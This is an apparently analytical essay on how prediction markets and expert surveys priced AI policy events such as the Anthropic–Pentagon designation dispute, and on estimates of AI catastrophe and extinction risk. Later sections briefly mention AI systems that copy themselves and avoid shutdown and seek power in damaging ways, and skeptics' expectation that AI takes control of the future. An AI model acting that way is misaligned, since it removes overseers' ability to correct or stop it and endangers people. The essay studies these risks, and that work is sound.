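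Crowds also gave odds on several sudden reversals that didn't happen. On March 12, Polymarket traders gave a 14% chance that Anthropic and the Pentagon would reach a deal before May 1. In mid-May, as Orrery recorded, they gave a 23% chance of a deal by the end of June, but the two sides were still in court in the fall. In early March, traders on Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* gave a 9% chance that the Defense Production Act would be used, and by mid-April the Pentagon still hadn't used it.

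A Polymarket contract on the removal of the designation by May 8 fell from 33.5 cents to 6 cents in one day. Even without hindsight, the higher price is hard to defend if it came close to the deadline. Under Polymarket's rules for *Anthropic’s supply chain risk designation removed by*, a temporary court order didn't count, and the Washington court wasn't going to hear the full case until May, so nearly all of the 33.5% would have had to be the chance that the government would change its mind. But Orrery showed no recent trades in the contract, so the fall may partly reflect changes in a few orders in a market with little trading.

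### How the wording decides

In early March 2026, Manifold traders gave a 95% chance that the designation would be "officially issued". By mid-April the price had fallen to 69%, even though the Pentagon had notified Anthropic in writing and a judge had blocked the designation. The designation had been issued in the ordinary sense, but the question required an entry on a government exclusion list or a published rule, contract clause or memo, and traders weren't sure that a letter to the company qualified.

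The other Manifold market had the opposite problem. Someone resolved it Yes based on Hegseth's post, and the question's creator then had it reopened because Anthropic said the Pentagon hadn't formally adopted the designation. For a few days, whether a trader was paid for the same event depended on who had written the question.

The designation was also much milder than Hegseth had announced, but a contract on whether it would happen would have paid the same either way. His post said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which might have cut the company off from the cloud providers it depends on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* contrasts the post with the formal letter, which relied on a much narrower law. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered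 only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Traders seem to have expected a milder designation. The price on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% on the news and then recovered to 83%.

A policy can continue after courts lift the legal designation attached to it. *Anthropic vs USG* estimated a 91% chance that Anthropic would remain effectively shut out of government work even if the courts lifted the designation, because President Trump had separately told agencies to stop using its products and few officials would want to defy him. Someone planning Anthropic's government sales needed that estimate, but no contract covered the question.

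Legislative questions have similar gaps. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* excluded similar bills and any version of SB 1047 so weakened that it did almost nothing. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* counted the bill only if it kept its "kill switch" clause, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. California passed an AI safety law the next year, but under another bill number, so it did not count for either question.

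In the same way, the ban on state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A contract on the ban would have resolved No and would not have covered the order. Questions about a "pause" have a similar problem. In July 2025 a European Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause in the EU's AI Act, and in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. A question on whether the EU would pause the Act in 2025 would almost certainly have resolved No because the delay was only a proposal, but a company preparing to comply had good reason to change its plans.

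Export controls can change through licensing while the rules stay in force. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant them, but a contract on "repeal" would have paid nothing because the license requirement was still in place.

A reader can roughly correct for narrow wording by dividing the price by the share of real policy changes that would satisfy the contract. If a contract on a formal ban of a certain model trades at 8 cents, and the reader thinks half of all serious restrictions would take some other form, such as a license requirement or pressure on cloud providers, then the chance of a serious restriction is about 16%. The share is a guess, but using 8% as the chance of a serious restriction assumes that the share is 100%. Broad questions need less correction. Astral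 Codex Ten's forecasting contest for 2026, for example, asked about an AI safety statute or executive order, so switching from one to the other wouldn't have changed the answer.

### Overpriced, underpriced or neither

The first table covers scheduled decisions, including some that ended as most people expected. The prices date from a few days to six months before the outcome.

| Scheduled decision | Crowd probability | Did it happen? |
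|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23% | No |
| SB 942 becomes law | 61% | Yes |
| California enacts an AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| New York enacts an AI safety law in 2025 | 24% | Yes |
| Congress bans state AI laws by July 14, 2025 | None found | No |
| A judge blocks the Anthropic designation | 76% | Yes |
| The designation is still in force on May 1, 2026 | 50% | Yes |
| Appeals court rules for Anthropic by August 31, 2026 | 55% | No |

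The seven probabilities add up to about 3.4, the number of events expected if the forecasts were correct, and five happened. If the events were also independent, five or more would happen about 18% of the time, but three of the seven concern the same dispute, so they are probably not independent. These cases are therefore not good evidence that crowds set probabilities for scheduled decisions too low or too high. Small crowds may underestimate the chance that legislatures pass laws, as they did with the two state safety laws, but two laws from one year are too few to act on.

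| Unscheduled act | Crowd probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | None found | Yes |
| The Pentagon invokes the Defense Production Act | 9% | Not by mid-April |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon make a deal before May 1, 2026 | 14% | No |
| The designation is removed by May 8, 2026 | 33.5%, then 6% | No |

The unscheduled acts that had a price also don't show whether crowds price such events too high or too low. If the three prices were correct (using the higher one for removal) and the events were independent, there was about a 52% chance that none of them would happen. The only act in the table that did happen has no known price from before the announcement, so it can't show that the crowd was too low. The three that didn't happen can't show that crowds overprice sudden acts, because people wrote those questions after the dispute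 had become news.

Only three of these prices were below 10%: 6% for SB 1047 becoming law unsigned, 9% for the Defense Production Act and 6% for removal. None of the three events happened, but that would be the result about 80% of the time if the prices were correct. With so little evidence here, the best guide to a low-priced contract on a vote or a signature is still the general record of political longshots, which tend to be overpriced. It helps to check first what stage the bill has reached, because using the wrong base rate can cause a much larger error than the longshot bias.

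The same cut is reasonable for a low-priced contract on an unscheduled act, unless an official has publicly threatened to act by a set date. The price then depends mostly on whether the official will follow through, and it is little help to know how often policy changes in general or how often longshots pay off on average. Hegseth carried out two of his three threats, canceling Anthropic's contract and designating the company.

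When no contract covers an unscheduled government action, a company can list the powers that officials already hold over it, such as licensing, procurement and emergency production orders, and estimate for itself the probability that each will be used.

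## Applying the evidence to AI risk estimates

A company can find out within a year or two whether officials used a power it worried about. Forecasts of a global catastrophe from AI are harder to check because they often run to 2100 and, in the case of human extinction, no one would survive to score them.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar reports the medians from October 2022. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds answers its expert panel gave between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

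| Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (2022) | AI catastrophe | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts (2022) | AI catastrophe | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts (2022) | Extinction from AI | 3% |
| 11 skeptics (2023) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned participants (2023) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
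| Expert panel (2026), if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe | 2% |
| Expert panel (2026), if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe | 10% |

The panel's two scenarios describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Hadshar also lists older Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction.

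The XPT experts' extinction estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap came from their catastrophe estimates, which differed by a factor of 5.6. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups roughly agreed on how likely such a catastrophe would be to cause extinction.

Who took part also matters. About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world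 is in general.

A looser definition of catastrophe can produce much higher risk estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a survey by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. The researchers counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the XPT's threshold.

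### Why no market can price extinction

Suppose an exchange offered a contract that paid $1 if AI caused human extinction by 2100. Nobody who bought Yes could collect, so Yes would be worth nothing to a buyer who held it to the end. A buyer of No would collect if humans survived, so No would be as good as a safe bond with the same date. This is true whether traders put the risk at 0.01% or 50%, so the price can't indicate which they believe.

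*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives a more general version. In standard theory, the price of an asset is the average of M × Y over all possible futures, where Y is what the asset pays and M is how much people today value an extra unit of consumption in that future. M is zero after extinction, so those futures add nothing to any price. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on investors' beliefs about futures where M is above zero.

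Traders could still buy Yes to resell it, as they do with the contract on the return of Jesus Christ. Interest would also affect the price far more than any small probability would. If cash earns 4% a year, $1 at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. Traders certain of survival would pay no more than that for No, so Yes could trade as high as 94.5 cents.

Sites that award points instead of money have the same problem. Points are useful only if humanity survives, so forecasters get the best expected score by entering 0%, whatever they believe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned a few months before the XPT that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

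The XPT rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The people who did this best gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. However, these groups had only 16 and 5 members, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts together a lot, so they may know each other's opinions without knowing more about AI.

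### Conditional questions

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if something else happened first, as the 2026 panel did. When the experts assumed rapid progress, their median estimate rose fivefold for 2100 and about twelvefold for 2030, from 0.08% to 1%.

To turn these answers into one overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in the panel's first survey, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. If every other outcome carried the 2% risk, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%. But the 23% is a forecast of how the panel will vote, and an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone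 will. Still, any probability of rapid progress would give a result between 2% and 10%.

Conditional questions also need the same wording as the unconditional ones. After the XPT, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI. But the follow-up question wasn't limited to extinction from AI, and superforecasters in the main tournament had put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming AGI, so some of the apparent increase may come from the wording.

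A conditional forecast is most useful if people can soon observe whether its condition is met. In a pilot by METR (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. The pilot was meant to help people interpret tests of how well AI can do AI research. Evaluators can run these tests now to check whether a condition is met, but the tests don't help them check an estimate of the chance of extinction under that condition.

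### Warning events

A market can price smaller disasters because the winning traders would survive to be paid. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by then.

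It is tempting to treat a contract on this event as an early warning of something much worse. How much it can warn of depends on how likely it was anyway:

P(catastrophe, given the event) = P(catastrophe) × P(event, given a catastrophe) / P(event).

If the event has a 62% chance of happening, its occurrence can multiply the probability of catastrophe by at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, because the probability of the event given a catastrophe can't exceed 1. A forecaster at 1% would move to 1.6% at most. The actual multiplier could be below 1, since some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. A contract on such an event also has the limitation that Taleb and Tetlock debated, because it pays the same dollar for 50 deaths as for 50 million.

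People could learn more from rarer warnings. The 22 participants in the 2023 project spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about extinction-level risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theoretical arguments had. If the answer was no, the concerned group would worry less, because those abilities would not have appeared despite years of progress.

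Even so, the participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. An accurate market on that question would be useful, but about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

### What interest rates can show

The price of a single bond reflects the risk of extinction, even though that risk cancels out in the ratio between two prices. If investors think they may not be alive in thirty years, a thirty-year bond is worth less to them today, so its interest rate must be higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that rapid growth would also raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates.

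In its simplest form, the argument uses a rule that economists call the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + δ.

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If γ is 1, that growth would raise real interest rates by tens of percentage points.

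In the January 2023 post that first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries.

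Even if the theory is right, this test can't distinguish between most of the crowd estimates. The next table converts each chance of extinction to δ by spreading it evenly over the 74 years to the end of 2100.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Added to the interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 0.005 |
| 3% (XPT experts) | 0.04 |
| 20% (the concerned group, treating its figure as extinction) | 0.3 |

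Low interest rates are evidence against a large near-term risk or explosive growth. But bond yields can move by 0.04 points in a day for reasons unrelated to AI, so low rates provide hardly any evidence about whether the probability of extinction is 0.38% or 3%.

Critics also dispute the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so it may not affect saving as simply as the rule implies. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, the gains from AI may go to households that own risky assets. The households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds could then expect to consume less, even though the economy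 is growing faster.

Fear of extinction raises interest rates, but fear of a disaster that most people survive can lower them. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would probably be poorer and glad to have any bond that still paid. Someone trying to estimate both fears from one interest rate would see only their net effect.

Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases when Metaculus' median date for AGI moved earlier. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

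In the simplest model, the average fall means a release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that extra money has no value) by 0.098 percentage points. The second interpretation is hard to take literally because thirty releases would have cut the yearly chance by almost three percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high, unless other news kept raising it. Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's mechanism, a rise in saving by the wealthy and an improvement in US government finances, and they say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Bond prices seem to react to AI, but nobody can yet convert the reaction into a probability of catastrophe.

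### Two corrections in opposite directions

Without a usable market price, readers have to judge the stated estimates directly, and evidence from other questions seems to conflict on how to adjust them. The overpricing of longshots and the tendency to overestimate change are reasons to lower a small probability, but crowds have also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise it.

The two corrections apply to different parts of the estimate. Suppose a crowd gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe because it sees a 10% chance of a certain capability and a 10% chance of catastrophe if that capability arrives. The table shows how the estimate changes if a reader applies Le's slope of 1.32 for Kalshi prices, raises the chance of the capability to 60%, or does some of each.

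| Correction | Chance of the capability | Chance of catastrophe given the capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Slope of 1.32 on the final figure | not used | not used | 0.23% |
| More likely capability | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| More likely capability, slope on the catastrophe figure | 60% | 5.2% | 3.1% |

The highest result is about 26 times the lowest. Applying both corrections doesn't bring the estimate back to the published 1%, so the two errors don't cancel out and that figure still needs correcting.

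#### What would justify a cut

Lowering 1% to 0.23% makes sense only if the forecasters exaggerated small chances as much as Kalshi's traders did. Le fitted the slope to market prices between 5 and 95 cents, and nobody has tested it on survey answers near 1% about the year 2100.

The record of Metaculus users is a closer match, because extinction by 2100 is also a question about whether something happens before a deadline. When users forecast 25% on such questions, the actual odds of Yes were about 38% lower than the forecast implied. Cutting the odds by the same proportion would turn 1% into 0.62%, a much smaller change. This adjustment still assumes that an error on ordinary news questions carries over to an event that has never happened.

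#### What would justify an increase

Forecasters have made a change about as large as raising the capability figure from 10% to 60%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in the XPT's follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and 23 AI experts gave 20%. In its June 2026 update on AI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts saw a 75% chance that it would be by 2065. Multiplying the two gives a 60% chance by 2065.

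The panels had different members and used different definitions, so the increase doesn't purely reflect forecasters changing their minds. The XPT's low scores on benchmark questions suggest that its superforecasters expected too little progress, but a model can do well on a mathematics test long before it can replace most workers.

Estimates of capability also depend heavily on how the organizers ask. The same superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance by 2070 of AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. When Hadshar fed their forecasts of spending and technical progress into a model built by Epoch AI, the result was a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar warns that this isn't the forecasters' own view, since they didn't choose the rest of the model. Still, the gap is fourteenfold, so a reader should check where a capability figure came from before correcting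 it.

Raising the estimated chance of powerful AI has little effect on a risk estimate if that chance is already high. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Raising either figure to 100% would increase that group's risk estimate by less than a seventh. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its capability estimate gives about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, which is roughly 170 times as high. So the groups disagreed almost entirely about what happens once powerful AI exists.

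The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate has more steps but a similar structure. Hadshar quotes his probabilities for 2070:

- 65% that people can build and afford AI systems able to plan and seek power
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and use them
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some of the systems seek power in ways that do damage on the scale of $1 trillion

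Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Their product is about 14%, and further steps bring Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5%. Even if the first step were certain, his estimate would rise only to about 7.7%. Errors in the later steps could change the estimate far more.

#### The part without a track record

Forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how often AI with such abilities causes a catastrophe, so they choose a comparison. The skeptics in the 2023 project mostly started from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. XPT teams that gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people in remote places would survive and that humanity would defend itself. Teams that gave high estimates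 replied that AI might have many methods, such as engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

Neither the longshot record nor the benchmark record can settle that argument. The skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics' low figure for 2100 therefore depends largely on powerful AI taking centuries to gain control after it appears, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

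Faster progress may change the chance of catastrophe as well as the chance of the capability. Both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel wrote that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. But if very capable AI arrives early and then operates for years without showing dangerous behavior, the chance of catastrophe should fall. A reader who raises the capability figure to 60% and leaves the catastrophe figure at 10% assumes that these effects balance, which nobody has established.

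### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

One way to choose between the camps would be to see which forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the XPT's 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

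On the simplest interpretation, the result discredits neither camp. It doesn't justify dismissing the experts' 3% on the grounds that worried people forecast poorly, or the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that calm people do. But it doesn't prove that accuracy and worry are unrelated. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected. The groups also differed in accuracy by at most 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare.

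Another interpretation is that these questions were the wrong test, since most of them weren't about AI progress. The experts did better on the four AI test results but worse on green hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone's forecast of hydrogen prices in 2024 is very weak evidence about whether AI systems will seek power in 2060. People who disagree completely about 2100 can also expect nearly the same things over the next two years, in which case both sides would predict equal short-run accuracy.

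Participants who argued strongly that AI was dangerous made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing result is far away. That could explain high estimates, but it applies to low ones too, since a skeptic who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% is just as safe from embarrassment.

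The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one of them is a better test. It asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he doesn't. Only five AI experts answered, and even a clear result would mainly test beliefs about AI capability, not about what AI does afterward.

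### Making a decision with an uncertain estimate

Someone who has to use the 1% estimate from the example should report the range and the assumptions behind it, such as "0.2% to 6%, with the high end assuming a 60% chance of the capability and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives." A colleague who disagrees with an assumption can then change that figure. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the chance of catastrophe given the capability could be far from 10% in either direction.

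The range may be precise enough for the decision at hand. Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a safety program would cut the risk by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. The program is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 × $100 trillion > cost.

At a cost of $50 billion, the threshold is a risk of 0.5%, which falls inside the range. If the risk is 0.2%, the program prevents $20 billion of expected loss, $30 billion less than it costs. If the risk is 6%, its net benefit is $550 billion. Someone unsure which of these two figures is right should therefore approve the program if the 6% figure has more than about a 5% chance of being correct.

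Caution doesn't justify every program, though. If the program costs $500 billion, the threshold rises to 5%. Funding it when the risk is 0.2% wastes $480 billion, while refusing when the risk is 6% gives up only $100 billion. The program is therefore worth funding only if the 6% estimate has at least about an 83% chance of being right. For a program that costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.01%, which is below both estimates, so it is worth funding whichever one is right.

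The $100 trillion figure is open to dispute. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth, and the answer changes greatly with how strongly people dislike risk. Even under its more conservative assumptions, it concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

The XPT's superforecasters and experts disagreed over the risk from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent global catastrophes.
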